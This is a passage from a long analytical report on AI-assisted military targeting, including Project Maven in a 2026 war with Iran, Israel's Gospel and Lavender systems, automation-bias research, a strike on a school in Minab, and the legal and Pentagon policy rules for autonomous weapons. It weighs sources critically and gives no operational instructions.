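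Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system for targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or senior officers, and have it rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Ranking by importance is much harder to check than ranking by distance. An officer can confirm on a map that one aircraft is 40 kilometres from a target and another is 90, but has no similar way to confirm that a communications node matters more than a missile battery, because that depends on the commander's aim. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that language models also produce false analysis that sounds persuasive. An officer may find it harder to doubt a fluent paragraph about why a radar matters than a yellow box around a blurred shape.

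The new lists also depend on the damage reports. If a report wrongly describes a destroyed radar as working, the software may propose it again, and a second strike could hit people who have come to help the wounded.

### Targets that Maven helped to strike

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and about 13,000 in 38 days. Writers disagree about Maven's role in the strikes. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to "help strike" the first 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" those targets.

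The Pentagon describes Maven's role in vaguer terms. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" the strikes on more than 13,000 targets. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley says that the operation "leveraged" Maven. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief swore in a lawsuit that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

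All of these verbs could cover very different cases. Maven might have detected a missile launcher that nobody knew about, or analysts might have listed a factory years earlier and staff used Maven only to find an aircraft to strike it. A White House count that Klare cites included 1,450 industrial targets. Factories don't move, so planners could have chosen many of these before the war. Manson says many other targets were probably on the move, which makes a larger role for the software more likely.

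The figure of 13,000 is therefore poor evidence of how many targets software selected, though it is good evidence of the campaign's size. Counting the targets that software selected would require a record of who or what first proposed each one. Even members of Congress may not have this record, judging by NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

The pace of the strikes does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people could have been reviewing targets at once, and commanders had probably approved some of them before the first day.

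### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted measure of Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched an exercise, so this is better evidence than a company's claim. But the study was mainly about how the Army developed the software, and it doesn't explain how the two cells' performance was measured.

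The 20 people also relied on the work of others. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and other people labelled images and maintained the models, so some of the labour had moved to jobs that nobody counts as targeting.

Later writers have overstated the result. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* suggests that AI brought the number down to about 20 in Iran, but the original figure comes from an exercise. Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Sandboxx described this goal, or one very like it, as an existing ability to nominate 1,000 targets an hour.

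If 20 people did make 1,000 decisions an hour between them, each would have at most 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to reject a tractor that the software had labelled a tank, but it is very little time to find out who lives next to a suspected command post.

According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. US forces struck far fewer, an average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. This is consistent with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, which *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports. If the software proposed 5,000 targets on a day when forces struck 340, about 93% of them would have been dropped before a strike, many probably because they ranked too low.

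Claims about time saved are just as unclear. Stanley testified that the software cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. These may be different measurements, and a reader who remembers only "seconds" could easily think that a whole strike can be planned and approved in seconds.

### How accurate are the detections?

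In the test that most articles cite, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. For tanks in snow, its accuracy fell to 30%. Just Security places the test early in Maven's development, while Tech Brew and the Brennan Center date it to 2024. Either way, the result is old by the standards of computer vision and shouldn't be used to judge the system's performance in Iran.

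No newer overall rate is public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which develops Maven's computer vision, advertises "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. CSIS reports that Maven as a whole has improved dramatically since the exercises, which is plausible, but no published number shows how much.

A single accuracy rate is useful to a commander only if the test images resemble the place where the next strike will happen. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. The models also performed poorly on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

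A person who reviews the software's output can correct some of its mistakes but not others. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. At the 2024 rates, analysts working alone would find 84 and the software would find 60. An analyst who checks only the software's boxes can delete those wrongly marked as tanks, but will find at most 60 tanks, however careful they are, because the other 40 have no box.

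This argument against the software is weaker if analysts would not have examined the images without it. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellites' imagery. Without a model that finds 60 tanks, nobody would look for tanks in most of those images.

Probasco reports that soldiers using the software in the exercises noticed its performance drop as the weather changed, and that some disabled algorithms that had become less accurate. This is encouraging, but it required users who knew what good results looked like and had time to compare the software's output with them.

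### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends structures and equipment as targets, while its Lavender system scores people. According to the NZ Herald, Gospel searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, then produces the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. A former military leader who worked on the systems said they could do a week's work in 30 minutes, for example by finding small changes in years of satellite footage that suggested a buried launcher.

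Lavender gives a person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Membership is much harder to check than a suspected launcher, which a drone can photograph again. An analyst who doubts a score may have to go back to the same phone and location records that produced it. People also move, so a strike on a correctly identified fighter may kill a family that was not there when the analyst approved the target.

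A system that scores people needs a cut-off to decide whom to list as targets, and moving the cut-off changes the list. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 9,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are militants. If commanders want more targets and lower the cut-off to add another 10,000 people, only 6,000 of those might be militants. The number of people wrongly listed would then rise from 1,000 to 5,000. An officer who reviews one name at a time would have trouble noticing this change, because the system has marked every name the officer sees, both before and after it.

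*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used the Lavender system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had borrowed a militant's phone.

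The Israeli military rejects this account. In April 2024, it replied that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. It later told The Washington Post, in a statement quoted on Slashdot, that its AI tools had "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools don't make decisions autonomously.

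The two accounts can both be partly true, since an officer can sign off on every target and still spend 20 seconds on each. The accounts conflict over whether analysts examined the evidence for themselves. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but they described work they had done. The military could answer them with records of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened, but it hasn't published any.

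The number of targets attacked doesn't show how much the AI chose either. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Daniel, 2026) cites an army statement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Tech Brew reports a former Israeli chief of staff's claim that one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas people had produced about 50 a year. At that rate, the system would have supplied 3,500 targets in 35 days, less than a quarter of the total. The rest must have come from older lists, other systems, human analysts or a faster version of the software.

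### Why rules for weapons fit badly

Suppose Maven detects a truck, ranks it first and proposes an aircraft with a guided bomb to strike it. An officer approves after five seconds, and the bomb flies to the coordinates. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator has selected the target, so this doesn't count as using an autonomous weapon. If engineers put the same computer-vision model inside the bomb and let it pick the truck after launch, the directive's requirements for autonomous weapons would apply, even though the model could make the same mistake in both cases.

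Those requirements include senior review and testing before the military fields a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive doesn't set out how the military should use and test AI more generally. Weapon tests also suit equipment that stays the same for years, but the Army developed Maven in 90-day cycles during the exercises, and Manson describes engineers retraining its algorithms overnight early in the war in Ukraine. A test may therefore provide little information about the software that staff are using three months later.

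It isn't obvious whether Maven should count as a weapon. Probasco calls it a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or describes targets but doesn't release a weapon itself. But according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, wholeheartedly agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system. Each description fits part of the software. Maven can send instructions to a rocket launcher, but it also helps staff process requests to share intelligence with allies, and a weapons review of that function would make no sense.

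A better rule would apply to any function that shapes target selection, whatever the product is called. The House Armed Services Committee moved in this direction in June 2026. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI meant to "support" or "recommend" decisions in targeting and mission planning. One analyst called the extension a "big change".

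The laws of war and the rules of engagement already govern every strike, whether a person or a program proposed it, which is a fair argument against new rules. But officers apply those rules to one target at a time, so they can establish that a target is lawful without anyone asking why the software selected it or what it left out.

### Does the software leave more room for judgement?

The best argument for these platforms is that they could collect data for analysts and leave them more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97% of their time collecting data and about 3% analysing it. The software can also detect things that people miss. Kraus writes that during one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the video had seen.

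Joseph Votel, a retired general who favours AI in target selection, makes a similar point about speed in Task & Purpose, a military news site. Stanley argues that people and machines make different mistakes and can check each other. This is reasonable if the person has information the machine lacks. Otherwise both can make the same mistake, as two receivers with the same threat library can.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which the software labelled friendly jets as missiles, are good evidence against the claim that the machine can't be worse than a human. A member of the Maven team made that claim to Manson, and also said that an algorithm "would never have taken" a shot that killed friendly troops in 2011.

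Critics worry that people will stop exercising the judgement that the software was supposed to support. An Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first told Manson about rapidly accepting the algorithm's recommendations: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that the targeter could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. This is only one officer's account, and the recommendations may all have been correct.

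A correct detection can also lead to a bad decision. In 2019, during the US raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed near the compound, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the strike killed two men and that a third lost an arm. The survivor said the men were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was someone's decision to treat it as hostile. Without Maven, though, people might never have noticed the vehicle.

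Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia after the military deployed Maven there in December 2017 and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The finding undermines the claim that AI has already made war safer. It doesn't show that Maven caused more deaths, because the military keeps secret how many strikes used it, and commanders or their orders may have changed at the same time.

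Faster target production can also remove a limit on bombing. Ben Daniel recounts an exchange, first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, from about two days into the Gaza war. Israel's military chief told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and the prime minister asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. He was told that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. If the account is accurate, slow approval was limiting the bombing, whether or not it improved individual decisions.

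Whether analysts get longer to think about each target therefore depends on how an armed force uses the time that software saves. By Cukor's figures, an analyst with an hour for each target had less than two minutes to think about it. If software cuts the data-gathering to ten minutes, the analyst could spend the other 50 thinking about that target, or handle five targets an hour with about two minutes of thought for each. In testimony, Stanley reported faster timelines, more users and a count of targets, but not how long anyone spent examining each one.

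## Does human approval catch wrong targets?

An approval step prevents a wrong strike only if the person approving notices the mistake and then refuses. For decades, psychologists have used simulations to test whether people notice a machine's mistakes, and they have found that people often accept a wrong answer even with the evidence against it in front of them. The most important real case is the strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026, where the error seems to have come from an old database and not from AI.

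### Experiments with bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking. People may miss something the machine did not flag, or act on something it got wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of mistake in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students carried out simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and others with only the instruments. The researchers told those with the aid that it could fail and that the instruments were reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

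Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied the problem in a task closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Students and online volunteers briefly saw a series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. They knew that the robot might be wrong. Across two experiments, they reversed their answer in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

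The participants made up their own minds before hearing from the robot, which gave them an advantage over an officer at a headquarters, who usually sees the software's label first. But they had only a fleeting memory to go on, and a person with weak evidence has some reason to listen to advice. The students in the 1999 experiment did not have that reason, because they had reliable instruments on the screen.

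In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and compared the effects of advice from an AI and from a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most experience. The study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training, so it doesn't quite establish that a one-day AI course could make officers worse at approving targets, though an armed force might draw that conclusion.

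The engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings argued in 2004 that time-critical targeting is especially prone to this bias, because people stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) later tested the effect of workload by having 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets. Those supervising 16 did markedly worse on three performance measures and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time.

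These experiments do not show that officers approve 65% of wrong targets. No lives were at stake in the simulations, and most participants had no military training, no colleagues to ask and no second sensor. Real staff may be more careful, or they may be more tired and more afraid of letting an enemy escape. The robot in the 2024 experiment was also wrong far more often than useful software would be. People have better grounds to trust software that is right 99 times out of 100, but they get very little practice at spotting its errors. None of the four studies used a language model that can write a persuasive paragraph about why a target matters.

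### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes satellite images showing changes to the building and its grounds between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between the building and the base, watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school had also had an online presence for years.

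Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from leaks to newspapers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. Officers at US Central Command then reportedly produced coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's old label without checking it against current images.

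The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, but its age doesn't fully explain the mistake. The imagery would date from 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the sports field had been there for about three years. If both reports are right, a reviewer could have found the school in the old imagery. The unnamed sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describe the changes as subtle and say that reviewers who did not compare images from different years would have had little reason for doubt.

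US doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. The case is much stronger evidence against relying on human review if the school passed vetting than if staff skipped the step.

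| Claim | Main evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit a working school | Images, interviews and a UN investigation | Established |
| The United States fired them | Tomahawk fragments and video, the UN investigation, and a US admiral's testimony | Very strong, though the administration has not accepted responsibility |
| The school building was the intended point of impact | UN investigation | Strong, and consistent with the leaks |
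| The target database held an outdated label | Unnamed officials, through several news organisations | Probable |
| A 2019 note never reached the database | Los Angeles Times report | Plausible, but no official document confirms it |
| Staff skipped the optional vetting | None | Unknown |

The first reports of US responsibility came within two weeks. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting said that an initial inquiry pointed to the US military (Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). ProPublica reported that President Trump had blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had failed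 to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House and the State Department rejected its findings (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

Published death tolls for the school strike range from 156 to at least 175. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 children, and an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 in March, Iranian state media said 168, and Lawfare gives at least 175. The two lowest counts are probably the most reliable, because they nearly agree and separate children from adults. But the Associated Press still had no complete list of the dead in July (*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 95.5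 WSB, 2026).

The number of missiles that hit the school is also uncertain. Just Security describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal gathered pupils in a prayer room, which the second strike hit. A single approval may have covered all three missiles. If so, nobody would have been prompted to reconsider after the first explosion, even though parents already knew children were inside.

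The Pentagon has not published a final report that could settle these questions. It opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

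### Was AI to blame?

Officials have said that an AI error was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. The label dates from when the building belonged to the base. That had ended by 2016, and Project Maven began in 2017, so Maven can't have made the original mistake.

The software could still have passed the mistake along. Just Security raises the concern that Maven, or a similar tool, may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the question of whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can make existing failures worse by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. O'Connor mentions news reports of "an over-reliance on AI". All of this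 is possible, but nobody has published evidence of how the software processed the target. Maven's records could show whether it proposed or ranked the school, and what the approving officer saw.

There is a better case that AI could have prevented the strike. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice something odd can request a computer-vision comparison of satellite images from different dates, but it is unclear whether anyone did. An internet search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software should automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

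### Eighty-six seconds

At the first day's pace of 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds, ten reviewers working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and fifty would have had 72. If reviewers should be busy no more than 70% of the time, as the Navy experiment suggests, ten reviewers would have had about ten minutes per target.

These figures are only illustrations, because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets. Much of the work also probably came before the war. Albergotti's sources say that the military compiled the target list over decades, that military lawyers scrutinized it, and that each target was checked again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Ten reviewers with the full 48 hours could have spent about 29 minutes on each target.

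That reserve of prepared targets shrinks as a war continues. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July, Cooper had told officials in Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. Targets that staff add during a war rest on fresher intelligence but have had less review. The main danger may therefore shift from old files that nobody has questioned on the first day to new ones that staff have not had time to question a month later.

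Oliverio reported that review time was also a concern at the congressional hearing of 16 September, where witnesses doubted that human approval was enough. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented Central Command, so the hearing was a poor source of evidence on how its reviewers had worked.

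One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at Carnegie, later told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. The concern is reasonable, and the Navy experiment gives it some support, but Minab is a poor example of it because the military had almost seven years to act on the analyst's note.

### What an approving officer needs

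An officer who spends an hour rereading a file with a wrong label will probably still believe the label. According to Just Security, review by military lawyers would not have exposed the error either, because it would have started from the outdated classification. To catch such a mistake, the officer needs independent information that could contradict the file, such as a new satellite image, a public map or a colleague's knowledge of the town.

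Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the file might catch one. A reviewer with a new image of each site might catch eight, but might also wrongly hold back 5% of the 990 valid targets. The second reviewer would then prevent seven more wrong strikes but delay about 50 valid ones. The delay matters a great deal if the target is a missile launcher on a truck. It usually matters much less for a building, although on the first day of a war the attacker may lose the advantage of surprise.

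Officers may be reluctant to refuse targets partly because they will usually look wrong when they do. With the same numbers, the second reviewer refuses about 58 targets, and about 50 of those refusals turn out to be mistaken, even though the reviewer is doing the job well. The day's figures show valid targets that were held back, but when a refusal spares a school, nothing shows that the officer was right. If a commander judges officers by the number of targets struck, a sensible officer will learn to approve. Feldstein thinks that US leaders have focused too much on that number.

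An officer who refuses a target therefore has to face no penalty, and the refusal has to stop the strike. The officer has little authority if a superior can reverse the refusal without new evidence, or if the software sends the target to the next person in the queue. Formal authority isn't enough on its own. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could have held their fire, but their training had taught them to trust the system.

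Competent reviewers are also scarce, according to Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. A reviewer has to recognise a playground from above and also know when the software tends to fail, and an officer might be very good at one but very bad at the other. Shanahan still sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, which seems right for a fixed site that analysts could photograph at any time.

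Time for review helps only if the officer also has access to current information and the authority to reject a target. Ten minutes is plenty to compare a target with a current map on the next screen, but far too little if the officer has to request an image from another agency and wait until the next day for it.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts more weight on what happens after a strike. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Without that check, officers can't learn from their wrong approvals to spot the next one, and commanders can't tell whether reviewers refuse too often or too seldom.

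### People also make these mistakes without AI

Supporters of AI targeting can fairly reply that people have a terrible record without it. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Lawfare lists a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed 10 civilians, including seven children.

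The problem extends beyond a few famous accidents. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014, and found deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In one case in Ramadi, Iraq, American forces struck a building after they saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was a child, into a fighting position.

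This record is strong evidence that human judgement alone is not a safe standard. It doesn't show that adding software makes strikes safer, because nobody has published error rates for comparable strikes with and without AI. Albergotti compares the problem to self-driving cars, whose occasional horrific crashes can obscure a better overall record. The companies that run those cars can count their crashes, but an air force may never find out who was inside a building it struck.

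Albergotti also acknowledges that automation can increase the number of strikes. Suppose an air force hits 100 targets a day and 2% of them are wrong. If software halves the error rate but lets the force hit 340 targets a day, the number of wrong strikes rises from 2 to 3.4 a day. Over a whole war, the lower error rate means fewer wrong strikes in total if the force would eventually have hit the same targets anyway, but the total may well rise if the software keeps adding targets to the list.

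Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Using AI this way is sensible if the software draws on information missing from the target file. But an analyst had already noticed that the site in Minab had changed. A program that detected the change again in 2026 would have helped only if its warning had reached the person approving the strike.

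## What do law and government policy require?

The UN mission that investigated the school strike in Minab faulted the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify the target. The mission could reach that finding without knowing whether an officer had been in the loop or on the loop, because the law of armed conflict requires neither. Governments have added standards of human judgement through policy, and the AI company Anthropic tried to keep its own limit in its contracts. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

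### Duties that fall on people

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main legal duties in choosing targets: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Britain and Australia have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts the same basic duties as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighters, weapons and command posts. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and choose methods that reduce civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

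Proportionality is the hardest of these to automate. Suppose a program correctly estimates that a strike on a radar would kill two civilians. Destroying the radar may be worth a great deal if bombers have to fly past it tonight, and almost nothing if the commander has just cancelled the raid. The sensor data on the radar and the houses around it would be the same in both cases.

These duties bind people because only people and states can answer for breaking them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 likewise places the duty to obey the law of war on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. A commander who sends a homing weapon into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships may therefore comply with the law even if nobody approves each hit, while an officer who approves a strike after five seconds, without opening the current image of the site on the next screen, may well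 break it.

The duty to call off an attack is harder to meet. Operators who cannot contact a weapon after launch cannot cancel its attack if a school bus drives up. This matters much more for a drone that patrols for four hours than for an artillery shell.

The law's requirements depend heavily on what counts as one attack. Suppose the drone hits three radars during those four hours. If the launch was the attack, the commander had to verify and weigh everything beforehand. If each hit was a separate attack, someone had to judge each one, or at least foresee it closely enough for the earlier judgement to cover it. States have not settled which reading is right, and the protocol's drafters had little reason to settle it in the 1970s.

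Most of the rules on choosing targets for attack probably don't apply to briefly jamming a radar, because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence and such jamming probably isn't one. Armed forces must still take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations. Jamming that foreseeably makes an airliner crash is more likely to count as an attack, because its consequences are violent.

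The protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. That check can stop a weapon that nobody could aim properly, but it is a weak safeguard against a bad decision to use a lawful weapon, because lawyers carry it out long before anyone picks a target.

### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

US policy goes further than the law of war in some respects. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target and requires designs "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The word "allow" means that designers have to make this judgment possible, and "appropriate" means that a commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target before launch may already have exercised enough of it.

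Some requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its users intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from the operator. Its display must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

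Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. By the second, the developers must have demonstrated that trained users can exercise judgement with the weapon, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

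An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures become substantially different. The directive does not define how much change is substantial. A team that retrains a target-recognition model every week could accurately describe each change as small, yet after a year the weapon could behave very differently from the one officials approved.

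The directive lists four exemptions from senior review. The first covers weapons that are only ever semi-autonomous. The second and third cover supervised weapons that defend people, bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, provided they select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles therefore qualifies, but a sentry gun that fires at intruders doesn't. The fourth covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

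| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks targets at a headquarters | Probably not, because it isn't a weapon system | No |
| Missile that attacks a target its operator selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Yes | No |
| Autonomous jammer aimed at radars | Yes, if it counts as a weapon system | Usually not |
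| Drone that picks which radars to destroy | Yes | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it |
| Autonomous cyber tool | No | No |

In urgent cases, any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The separate testing rules and the law of war still apply. But the directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit on the waiver. A new weapon is also most likely to meet untested conditions when it is urgently needed in wartime.

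The directive sets a demanding standard on paper, probably stricter than those most armed forces have published. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon also doesn't routinely publish its reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often officials have refused a weapon or sent one back.

### The exemption that covers jammers

The directive applies to "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force", so it can cover an autonomous jammer. But because a radar is materiel and jamming it is non-kinetic and usually non-lethal, an autonomous jammer can qualify for the fourth exemption and enter service without the senior reviews. It must still meet the requirements on human judgement, testing, and limits of time and area.

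This exemption is sensible for a jammer that protects an aircraft, because a few senior officials could not keep up with constant changes to its software. Its weakness is that it depends on what the jammer is aimed at, regardless of who else relies on the frequency. A jammer that cuts off both a hostile drone's control link and a paramedic's radio is still exempt, because its target is materiel and its force is non-kinetic.

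High-power microwaves are also hard to classify under this wording. They can burn out a radar permanently, but because they do so without a projectile or an explosion, they might still count as non-lethal and non-kinetic. The exempt force must also be consistent with a separate Pentagon directive, which describes non-lethal weapons as designed to incapacitate people or equipment while minimising deaths and lasting damage. A jammer that blinds an air-defence radar for 30 seconds so that bombers can kill its crew fits that description only if the jamming and the bombing count as separate acts. The public text doesn't resolve this, though Pentagon lawyers may have done so internally.

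A developer might also argue that a jammer isn't a weapon system. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, and a small drone that carries only a jammer could look like an unarmed platform. The jammer would avoid senior review under either argument, but if it isn't a weapon system, it would also avoid the directive's requirements on testing and human judgement. Whether a jammer is a weapon system therefore matters more than whether the exemption fits.

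Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. For example, a jamming drone modified to also dive into a radar needs the full review. A drone that only passes the radar's position to a missile crew probably doesn't, even though how it labels the radar may determine what the missile hits.

### An update that was due in September

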